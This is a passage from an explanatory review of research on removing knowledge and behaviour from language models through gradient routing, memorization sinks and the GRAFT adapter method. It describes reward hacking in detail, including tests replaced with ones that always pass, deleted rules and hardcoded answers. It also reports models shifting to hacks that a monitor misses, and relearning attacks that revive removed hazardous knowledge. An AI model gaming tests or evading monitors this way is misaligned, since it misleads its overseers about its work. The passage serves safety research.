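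Adapters are localized by design and do about as well as GRAM. The researchers call adapters a strong baseline, but say the experimental setting favoured them because it had little data per subject and only one pass through that data. GRAM's clearest advantage over adapters is when labels are missing.

### When half the labels are missing

For this experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and hid the labels of half the data. With filtering and the adapter method, they treated unlabelled text as general data. In GRAM, the core and all four modules predicted this text and learned from it. The researchers then deleted all the modules.

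| Method | General data | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Filter + LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The adapters now fail as badly as the filter because their frozen core was trained on the unlabelled virology papers. GRAM's core was trained on those papers too but ended up with much less usable knowledge, which the researchers attribute to absorption.

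GRAM's lead shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 after the attack, but this doesn't by itself show that most of the apparent removal was suppression. The two filtered scores don't change at all, probably because the imperfect filter had already let through so much text that the attack's half a million tokens made no difference. At this size each subject has about 20 million tokens, and the filter let through about 10 million of them, twenty times as many as the attack adds.

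A better comparison is a filtered model of the same size with complete labels. In the scaling runs, which average over slightly different subjects, the attack raised that model's score from 0.50 to 0.66. GRAM's score with half the labels also rose by 0.16, about as much as that of a model without the knowledge. The rise alone is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge, though it doesn't rule it out. On these numbers, GRAM still beats an imperfect filter after the attack, but by less than the headline figures of 0.60 and 0.85 suggest. The researchers also had to change the sizes of GRAM's core and modules to get good results here, so a developer might not get them on the first attempt.

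### Does removal get more robust with size?

The scaling runs trained larger models on proportionally more data and held the four subjects at 1% of the general data. All the scores come from the configuration that keeps virology, so the removed subjects are cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The project page describes the trend as being for virology, but at 800 million parameters the score is exactly the average for the three removed subjects. Each of the last two columns gives the compute ratio before and after the attack.

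| Parameters | Tokens per subject | Attack text as a share of that | Filtering | GRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 |
| 100 million | 5.3 million | 10% | 0.58 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.99 |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% | 0.54 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| 400 million | 20 million | 2.6% | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.72 |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 |
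| 2 billion | 100 million | 0.5% | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 0.2% | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 |

The adapter model stayed within 0.03 of filtering throughout, always slightly lower. The researchers conclude that both removal and robustness improve with scale.

Much of the improvement in robustness with model size comes from how the test is set up. The attack always uses half a million tokens, but the ordinary model that sets the scale is trained on a hundred times more text about each subject at the largest size than at the smallest. At 50 million parameters, the attack made the filtered model better than the ordinary one, so the test can't detect removal at that size. At 5 billion, the attack uses only a five-hundredth as much text as the ordinary model saw on the subject. The attack should therefore move a filtered model's score less as size increases, and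 it does. Roland and colleagues say they expected this because the attack's budget is fixed.

Real attackers aren't limited to the fixed budget of fifty papers, though one could defend that budget because the material available to an attacker doesn't grow with the model. Keeping the attack at 1.3% of the subject's data would take about 3.2 million tokens at 5 billion parameters, which is still a small amount to collect. Nobody has published a test at that scale. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that filtering itself was effective and selective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

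The difference between GRAM and filtering is more informative about localization than either trend, because both models face the same attack. After the attack, GRAM scores 0.03 to 0.06 higher than filtering at every size up to 2 billion parameters and the same at 5 billion. Leakage may disappear in large models, but the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the researchers changed how they combined batches for the 5-billion-parameter model. That change also raised the model's score on virology, the kept subject, to 1.51. A trial with 200 million parameters suggests that the change hardly affects removed subjects before an attack (0.70 became 0.69), but the researchers don't report its effect after an attack. I would want to see two or three more runs before reading much into the 5-billion-parameter result.

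The drop before the attack, from 0.67 to 0.42 for filtering, has a different cause. Roland and colleagues think that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one also learns things found only in the specialised papers, which a filtered model has no other way to learn.

All of these scores compare a model with an ordinary model of the same size. As the researchers point out, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters corresponds to an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 100 million tokens per subject, while the complete 800-million-parameter model was trained on only 40 million. This comparison is loose because the average covers subjects with very different scores. But the compute ratio, like the leakage ratio, can fall while the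 model's absolute knowledge grows.

### Turning a module up gradually

In a further test on the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers multiplied one module's output by a weight $t$ between 0 and 1, with the other modules off:

$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = \text{core}(x) + t\cdot\text{module}(x)$$

As $t$ increased, the score on that module's subject rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the score on general data stayed flat. The adapters behaved the same way.

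This is good evidence that the module supplies the missing ability and that general performance doesn't depend on it. But we can't infer from it what the core still holds at $t = 0$. The made-up network that stored a melting point twice would pass the same test, even though its remaining parameters hold a complete copy of the fact. Its evidence would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 as $t$ increased, and it would start answering correctly at about $t = 0.67$.

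The researchers also looked at which words became harder to predict after deletion. In a sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed on ordinary words. MaxEnt produced the same pattern, and the knowledge it had targeted came back, so we can't tell from this pattern whether virology was removed or only suppressed either. The sentences were also hand-picked as illustrations.

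### Entangled subjects and later training

Some general abilities may be too close to dangerous ones to separate. A model that understands biology well may be able to work out a lot of virology. Roland and colleagues note that filtering the training data would then fail too, because no choice of data would remove the dangerous ability and keep the general one. Matching a filtered model would still show that localization had worked, but it would offer little protection. Roland and colleagues also measured only the loss on text, which usually predicts performance on practical tasks but may miss something important.

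The researchers did not test the modules after post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. These stages could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, have since tested a related post-training method called REX. It starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. REX copies the experts that the router selects most for hazardous text relative to general text, and trains only the copies on hazardous data. It trains the original experts on general data with the copies switched off, so that their hazardous knowledge gradually fades. The researchers then delete the copies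 and apply a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

REX reduced the accuracy of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%. REX clearly resists fine-tuning better, though 42.8% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

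In REX's procedure, however, the developer puts the removable experts back into the model during post-training to absorb any hazardous knowledge that the new data teaches or revives, then deletes them again before release. Someone who fine-tunes the public model doesn't have these experts, so the 42.8% describes a developer's own post-training better than it describes an attack.

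## Memorised texts and the neurons that hold them

A developer can plan a module for a subject such as virology, which fills thousands of documents, but many removal requests concern a single text, such as a copyrighted book or a page with someone's address. A language model has *memorised* a text if, given the opening, it can reproduce the rest almost word for word. To remove the text, a developer can search for the responsible neurons after ordinary training or assign neurons to each text before training. Searches are hard to check because nobody knows which neurons they should find.

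### Planting a text in known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got round this by planting texts themselves. Their neurons are the hidden units of the feedforward layers. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the list of weights through which it acts on the rest of the network, the layer's output is

$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

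Deleting a neuron removes its term from the sum.

For the planting benchmark, they took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data was from before 2021. For each sentence, they chose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random and trained only the $v_i$ of those neurons until the model knew the sentence almost by heart. They then ran several search methods and counted how many of the planted neurons each one found.

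The deletion benchmark uses texts that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, including 500 for each of two models from Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Given 32 tokens of such a text, the model could produce the next 48 almost exactly. The researchers didn't know which neurons held these texts, so they deleted the ones that a method picked and measured how far the share of the 48 tokens that the model predicted correctly fell. They also measured the fall on other memorised texts, which a precise deletion should not affect.

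The table gives results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each method picked 0.5% of the neurons in every layer. In the planting benchmark, 0.1% held the sentence.

| Search method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target text | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned on-off mask (Hard Concrete) | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Learned graded mask (Slimming) | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
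| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of activation | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The two mask methods train a mask that keeps as few neurons switched on as possible while still letting the model reproduce the text. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero to its actual value.

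All the methods clearly beat chance, but the 82.3% makes the method look more precise than it is, because it could pick five times as many neurons as there were to find. When it could pick only 0.1% of neurons, it found 46.4% of the right ones. Another method, which the researchers ran on smaller models, deletes neurons one at a time and records the effect. It did much worse than the masks, and redundancy is one likely reason. If either of two neurons is enough to recall a text, deleting one changes nothing, so the method scores both as unimportant.

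After the best deletion, the model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens correctly. A model that had never seen the text would also get some right, but the benchmark doesn't include such a model for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much of the memory remained.

In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one text tended to disrupt related texts. Deleting those for one postal address also disrupted other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the search was imprecise or the model uses some of the same neurons for related texts. If the neurons are shared, even a perfect search would find no set whose deletion removes one address without disrupting others.

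### How soon a pruned concept returns

Neither benchmark retrained the model after the deletion. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did retrain three small models, which they had first fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked all the neurons in each model by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, set the top half to zero and retrained the model on the labelling task.

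In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and wrong labels) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928. The researchers then searched again for neurons that responded to place names. The table gives each layer's share of these neurons, adjusted for the number of neurons left after pruning.

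| Layer of DistilBERT | Before pruning | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% |

The concept had been most concentrated in the last layer and came back mainly in the middle ones. In DistilGPT2 it also shifted to slightly earlier layers, while in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly. The neurons that came to represent it had often already responded to something related. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

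The speed of recovery is weak evidence that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining data was full of labelled place names, and the models had first learned the task in only three passes, so recovering in two doesn't clearly show that they had kept any of the concept. At least in DistilGPT2, the search also doesn't seem to have found the neurons that the task depended on most. Deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting random neurons as a control lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Because a concept can return elsewhere in the network, confirming that the deleted neurons are still at zero is little evidence that the concept is gone.

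### Where a fact is and where an edit works

After searching for where a model stores a fact, researchers often checked the result by editing the layer they had identified. If the edit changed the model's answer, they took this as a sign that the layer stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could recall.

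They located each fact by *causal tracing*. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

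If restoring some layers brought the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect means those layers carry information about the answer.

The researchers made the edits with ROME, a method that rewrites one fact by changing a single weight matrix in a chosen layer. They tried it at nine layers and measured how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer. Edits were generally no more successful in layers where tracing had a large effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

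Those percentages need some care, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer but the last. Most of the variation was probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. The result is more convincing because it also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer to unlearning. The tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

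Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing shows where information passes through the network, and a successful edit shows where someone can change the output, so an edit can suppress a fact without changing the weights that store it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) takes a more hopeful view and proposes editing the layers where the model looks up a fact, instead of those that tracing methods pick out, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that still reaches the activations.

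### What happened when researchers knew the location

Tracing might have failed because it identified the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, stored facts in weights they had chosen. They trained two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on 90% of the invented authors in TOFU, then trained the models on the other 10% while updating only a randomly chosen tenth of the $v_i$. They then made the models unlearn that 10% in two ways, once by changing only the weights that held the facts and once by changing an equally large random set of other weights.

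Knowing the location made no detectable difference to unlearning. The researchers compared targeting the known location with targeting a random region, using two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With one common method on Llama 3.1 8B, targeting the random region scored slightly higher (0.625 against 0.619).

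Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of parameters. That holds for the model's outputs, which their main measures score. But when they changed only the random region, the weights that had learned the facts stayed the same. Doing this suppresses the facts by design, and it scored as well as changing the weights that had learned them, so the measures don't distinguish suppression from removal.

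In a later study, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) attacked the models after unlearning and did find a benefit from knowing the location. They planted personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups, in models with one and seven billion parameters. They used a version of gradient routing to let each group's data update its own randomly scattered 5% of the weights in most of the layers. Ordinary text updated all the weights, so the models kept their general abilities.

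They then scored how precisely each unlearning method targeted the planted weights. The score is the probability that a random planted weight shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it suppressed the answers very well. A simple gradient method that they confined to the planted weights scored 0.915.

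The attack fine-tuned each model on other people's details. Leakage was the number of people, out of 100 forgotten, whose details appeared at least once in responses to 200 prompts. The confined method leaked the fewest email addresses, while two methods that first search for the relevant weights leaked a large share. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the confined method did, and one of the search-based methods leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The confined method also used a different objective from SimNPO, so location wasn't the only difference between them. Running the confined method's objective on a random set of weights would isolate the effect of location.

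The two studies suggest that a developer can suppress a planted fact by changing almost any part of the network, but that removing it more durably may require changing the weights that hold it. Both studies used planted facts, which seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

The newest search for naturally memorised text shows how easily a narrow measure can make such a search look successful. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traced which parameters contributed most to learning 64 memorised texts. In Pythia-1B, setting a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero stopped the model from reciting any of the texts and raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion parameters, deleting one attention head was enough.

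Reciting here means reproducing 32 tokens exactly, so a single wrong token counts as forgetting. The measure is so strict that 10–20% of the texts that earlier researchers had listed as memorised failed it before any deletion, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. If deleting one attention head stops the model from reciting so many unrelated texts, that head may well be part of a shared route for recall, with most of the content stored elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues say it is unclear how their deletions affect robustness, and a relearning attack would be the natural next test.

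How well unlearning can work also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model and kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. All three algorithms gave a better balance between forgetting and retention in models where the knowledge to be forgotten shared less structure with the knowledge to be retained. This is a reason to separate the two kinds of knowledge during training.

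### Neurons that switch on for one text

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed why it is hard to find the neurons that hold a memorised text when the text is ordinary prose. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. Using integrated gradients, they found neurons whose deletion removed the random strings with little harm to the model. The repeated stories were harder to remove, because the model memorised them with the same features it used to write other stories. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent leads to this kind of overlap.

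They then tried strict gradient masking, in which repeated stories update only the memorisation neurons and all other stories update only the general neurons. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because the repeated stories didn't update its general neurons. Deleting the memorisation neurons also did more harm the longer training went on, because they had been active in every prediction and the general neurons had adapted to their activity. SGTM avoids this second problem for labelled retain text by switching off the designated parameters.

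Their own method divides the neurons in each feedforward layer into 70% that are always on and 30% that form a pool of *sinks*. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the text appears. There are far more texts than neurons, so texts share neurons, but each text has its own combination. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

The method relies on forgetting. A repeated story still updates the shared neurons, but training on other texts partly overwrites what they memorised. The story's sinks are off for most other texts, so they retain more of the story. Once the sinks predict the story well, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it, as in Cloud and colleagues' account of absorption. In a test with one story that appeared every 40 steps, an ordinary model kept forgetting and relearning it, while the model with sinks held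 it more steadily.

An ordinary model had almost zero loss on the repeated stories. Deleting the sinks raised the loss to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Loss on new stories was about the same as an ordinary model's, so general ability survived the deletion. But the remaining gap of about a third on the repeated stories is substantial. If the model that had not memorised them had a loss of 1.5 (an invented figure), the ablated model's would be 1.0, and it would give the right token a typical probability of 37% instead of 22%. By that standard, the shared neurons still held part of the stories.

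The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mainly on web text. In these models, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. In the small models, the method still worked when identifiers were wrong 10% of the time, but it worked much less well at 50%.

All these figures measure word-for-word memory. *Memorization Sinks* includes no relearning attack and no questions about the stories' content, and it leaves resistance to adversarial extraction for future work.

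### Facts that appear in several sources

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan assigned sinks to sources. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its six million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. The article's title determined which 100 sinks switched on.

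Removing one article is harder to test than removing a whole subject, because other articles may contain the same facts. Suppose a chemist's year of birth appears in her own article and in one about her university. If the developer removes her article, the model should still be able to give the year, because it could have learned it from the other one. A test that counted every correct answer about her article as leakage would wrongly include this one, and a method that erased the year would remove something it should keep. The right reference is therefore a model trained without that one article, even if it can still answer some questions about the article's contents.

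The researchers turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured a *truth ratio*:

$$TR = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\text{average of } P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|} \text{ over wrong answers } \tilde a}$$

Here $\hat a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer to question $q$, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They sorted the facts into three kinds:

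- *Shared facts* appear in more than one article.
- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and a model retrained without it gets them wrong.
- *Inferred facts* also appear in one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, from general knowledge or a similar article.

They removed an article by switching off its sinks and using those of the most similar remaining article instead. In samples of 200 facts, the ratios for shared facts hardly changed, while most ratios for facts found in only one article fell towards zero. The average ratios were close to the retrained model's for all three kinds of fact. Inferred facts are the strongest evidence, since deletion left them in place just as retraining did. Two post-hoc methods lowered the ratios for shared facts about as fast as those for the article's own facts.

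The shared neurons still picked up some article-specific knowledge. On a quarter of Wikipedia, shrinking the pool, so that articles shared more sinks, slightly widened the gap between the ablated and retrained models. The model and an ordinary one of the same size had about equal general ability, averaging 56.0% and 55.5% on four standard tests. This is a fairly easy comparison because both models were weak. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, they scored 53.0% and 51.0%.

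These experiments removed one source at a time. If the developer had to remove both the chemist's article and the university's, the correct reference model would not contain her year of birth. But the method stores what several sources have in common in the shared neurons, so her year of birth would remain there even after both articles' sinks were switched off. Anyone who tried to remove virology one paper at a time would have the same problem. Grouping related texts into a single source before training avoids it, but only if the developer foresees what people will ask to have removed.

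### Relearning Harry Potter

Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning only in a second experiment, in which all seven Harry Potter books formed one source. They trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens of the books and general web text, and sorted the web text by meaning into 5,000 other sources. They trained the reference model on the web text alone.

With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model matched the reference model in its loss on the books' text and its score on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. An automated search for prompts that would make a model recite the books did about as well on both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. The model with its sinks off improved along nearly the same curve as the reference, while fine-tuning undid the effect of a post-hoc method within 10 steps.

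This is good evidence that the shared neurons did little to help the model relearn the books. The evidence comes from one collection of texts, and the attack measured how well the models predicted the books' prose, which depends on style as well as facts. Nobody has reported a relearning attack on the Wikipedia model, where a removed article overlaps with many others.

Switching sinks off also leaves their weights in place. Someone who downloaded the model could regenerate an article's mask from its title and switch the sinks on again without any training. A developer who publishes the weights would have to set those neurons to zero, which the researchers mention as an option, but their experiments tested the switch. Zeroing affects other articles, because each sink serves about 75,000 of them. Removing one article takes away 1.25% of the pool, so an average article would lose one or two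 of its 100 sinks in each layer. After 100 separate removals, the share of the pool that remained would be about

$$(1 - 0.0125)^{100} \approx 0.28$$

and a typical article that nobody had asked to remove would have lost 72 of its 100 sinks.

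## Reward hacking confined to a removable adapter

The modules and sinks described so far hold a model's knowledge. Gradient routing can also target a model's behavior, such as cheating on the tests that grade its programs. Deletion should remove the model's inclination to cheat but leave its knowledge of how to do it, because anyone who can program knows that a test consisting only of `return True` will always pass. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published a method for this called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

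In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that makes hacking easy to count. The model gets some numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and must reach a target, such as 98, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both. Training rewards the model if the returned test accepts the returned solution. A hidden check, never used in training, determines whether the solution solves the original problem. An attempt that earns the reward but fails the hidden check is a hack. The model can hack by replacing the test with one that always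 passes, by deleting the rule that each number must appear once, or by swapping in an easier problem.

### Training with a monitor that misses some hacks

In the main experiment, a monitor flagged every attempt that replaced the test and none of the other hacks. When Ward and colleagues lowered the reward for flagged attempts while training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the rule instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would see no hacking. Among the methods other than GRAFT, the run that looked best on the measures available to such a developer hacked on 28% of attempts.

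GRAFT leaves the reward alone. It freezes the original model and adds two adapters to every layer, each with 64 new hidden units. One adapter is removable and serves as the designated parameters. The other stays in the deployed model, so the remaining parameters are this kept adapter and the frozen weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
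2. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, with the gradient doubled.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters.
4. With the removable adapter off, the model attempts ordinary programming problems that offer no way to hack. These *anchor* attempts update only the kept adapter, and they train the model in the form that the developer will deploy.

The doubling compensates for flagged attempts changing only half of the new parameters. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty after all.

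The training algorithm also compares each attempt with others at the same problem. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average:

$$\hat a = \frac{r - \text{average reward of unflagged attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards}}$$

Here $r$ is an attempt's reward, and a positive $\hat a$ makes the attempt more likely in future. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn 1, and one honest failure earns 0. The average reward over all four attempts is 0.75, so before the division the honest solution gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. The kept adapter learns only from these two, so on balance training would push it away from its own outputs. The average over the unflagged attempts alone is 0.5, so the solution gets +0.5 and the failure gets −0.5, which sum to zero.

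### Switching the adapters on and off

The researchers could run the trained model with both adapters, with only the kept one, or with only the removable one. Running it with both shows whether the model learned to hack at all, since otherwise there is nothing to remove. Running it with only the kept adapter is the usual ablation test. Running it with only the removable adapter shows whether that adapter can produce hacking on its own.

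| Qwen3-8B | Attempts that hack |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Trained with a reward penalty | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing, removable adapter deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

These rates include the hacks that the monitor missed, because the hidden check doesn't depend on the monitor. In the version without routing, every attempt updated both adapters, and deleting half of the new parameters still left a hacking rate of 22%, so deletion alone isn't enough. Damage to the model doesn't explain the 1.6% rate either, because the ablated model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model in a version of the game that made hacking impossible. Ward and colleagues conclude from runs with the removable adapter alone that it held all of the hacking by the end of training.

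The three configurations could still miss a tendency to hack in the kept adapter. Like either copy of the melting point in the made-up network, the tendency could be too weak to show up when researchers count only completed hacks. A more sensitive test would take hacks written by the full model and compare the probabilities that the ablated model and the starting model assign to them.

The experiment was also easier than the hacks that the monitor misses would suggest. The model found the test-replacing hack and kept using it, while the kinds that the monitor misses never became common. Nearly all the hacking in training was therefore flagged, and flagged attempts can't update the kept adapter. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half the prompts allowed hacking.

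Tests on other programming tasks show that the removable adapter held something broader than one trick. On LeetCode problems with editable tests, the starting model hacked 11.5% of the time and the model with both adapters 39.6%, though this varied a lot between runs. Deleting the removable adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. Most of the extra hacking consisted of writing the visible test's expected answers straight into the program, which the model could not have learned from the number game. The anchor problems also came from LeetCode, so honest practice on them may have helped lower the rate there. But the pattern was the same on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training, with rates of 1.4% at the start, 8.7% with both adapters and 1.2% after deletion. In four of five further variations of the prompt, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model,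 so there was no extra hacking for the deletion to remove.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments to see what happens when unflagged hacks are common. In each environment, half of the prompts offered no reward for hacking.

| Task | Hack | Hacks the monitor misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
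| Add two numbers | Insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other marks between the numbers |
| Answer questions about objects | Insert the same four words | Answers that use only "indeed" |
| Answer questions about cities | Insert the same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions in a persona | Insert flattering words such as "lovely" | Answers without "beautiful" |

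Models trained with a penalty, or with flagged attempts filtered out, kept hacking, almost always in ways the monitor missed. With both adapters on, GRAFT's models used both detected and undetected hacks, and in some environments the undetected ones continued throughout training. These updated the kept adapter. Even so, once the removable adapter was deleted, GRAFT's models hacked less than models trained with any other method and still did better at the tasks than the starting model. This is stronger evidence that GRAFT limits leakage from unflagged examples than the Qwen3-8B result is.

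The anchor attempts in these runs came from the same environments, with a penalty on flagged hacks, so the kept adapter received some training against hacking. That training can't easily explain the lack of undetected hacks, because penalties alone encouraged such hacks. In another set of runs, the anchors were prompts that offered no reward for hacking, and the ablated models again did not hack. Without any anchors, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments, so a low hack rate there would mean very little.

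Hacking often fell substantially after ablation even with the monitor restricted to flagging a random tenth of the hacks it could recognise. GRAFT had a lower hack rate than the penalty at every level of detection, though often with worse task performance.

GRAFT failed on the addition task when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor detected with those it missed. The ablated model then hacked about 60% of the time. They report that the same swap did little harm in the city and persona tasks, where the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the hacks. By the published starting rates, the swapped monitor would detect roughly a fifth of the hacks in the addition task, about the same share as in the object task, where GRAFT worked. The share at the start of training therefore can't be the only thing that matters. How the share changes during training may matter more, and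 so may how well one kind of hack prepares the removable adapter for another.

### Asking the model to cheat

The largest test trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts instead of learning from a reward. The attempts came from Terminal Wrench, a collection in which other AI systems solve programming tasks or exploit flaws in their grading. Half of the training attempts were hacks. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks, so about 44% of the unlabelled attempts were hacks. Labelled hacks updated only the removable adapter, while almost everything else updated both the adapter and the trainable weights that remain after its removal.

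They then gave each model 99 new tasks with exploitable grading. In ordinary use, most methods, including GRAFT without routing, hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so this test barely distinguished them. The researchers therefore added a prompt that told the model to act as an authorised tester and find ways to pass the grading without doing the work.

| Qwen3-32B, told to hack | Tasks with a hack |
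| --- | --- |
| Untrained | about 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered data | about 30% |
| GRAFT without routing, one adapter deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 0% |

The differences are too large to come from the choice of tasks. Zero in 99 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Each result also comes from a single training run and one attempt per task, so another run might give a different rate.

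If a prompt draws out a supposedly deleted fact, the fact must have been in the weights. Drawing out a behaviour proves less. The model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on 30% of the tasks because it could hack and was told to, which is weak evidence about whether it would hack unasked. If GRAFT had only kept the model from learning to hack, we would expect a hacking rate of about 30%. The actual rate of zero is well below that reference and, like unusually slow relearning, needs its own explanation.

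The drop from 30% to zero must come from the kept adapter alone, because the frozen weights are the same as in the untrained model and the removable adapter is gone. Learning honest solutions isn't enough to cause this drop, since the filtered model learned from honest solutions too and stayed at 30%.

A simple model of the training suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the log-odds of hacking are $b+k+f$, where $b$ comes from the frozen model, $k$ from the kept adapter and $f$ from the removable one, and let $p$ be the resulting probability. Each hack in the data pushes the log-odds up by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and each honest attempt pushes them down by an amount proportional to $p$. Of all the training attempts, 40% were unlabelled hacks, 50% were honest and 10% were labelled hacks. Ignoring the few anchor updates, the average pushes are

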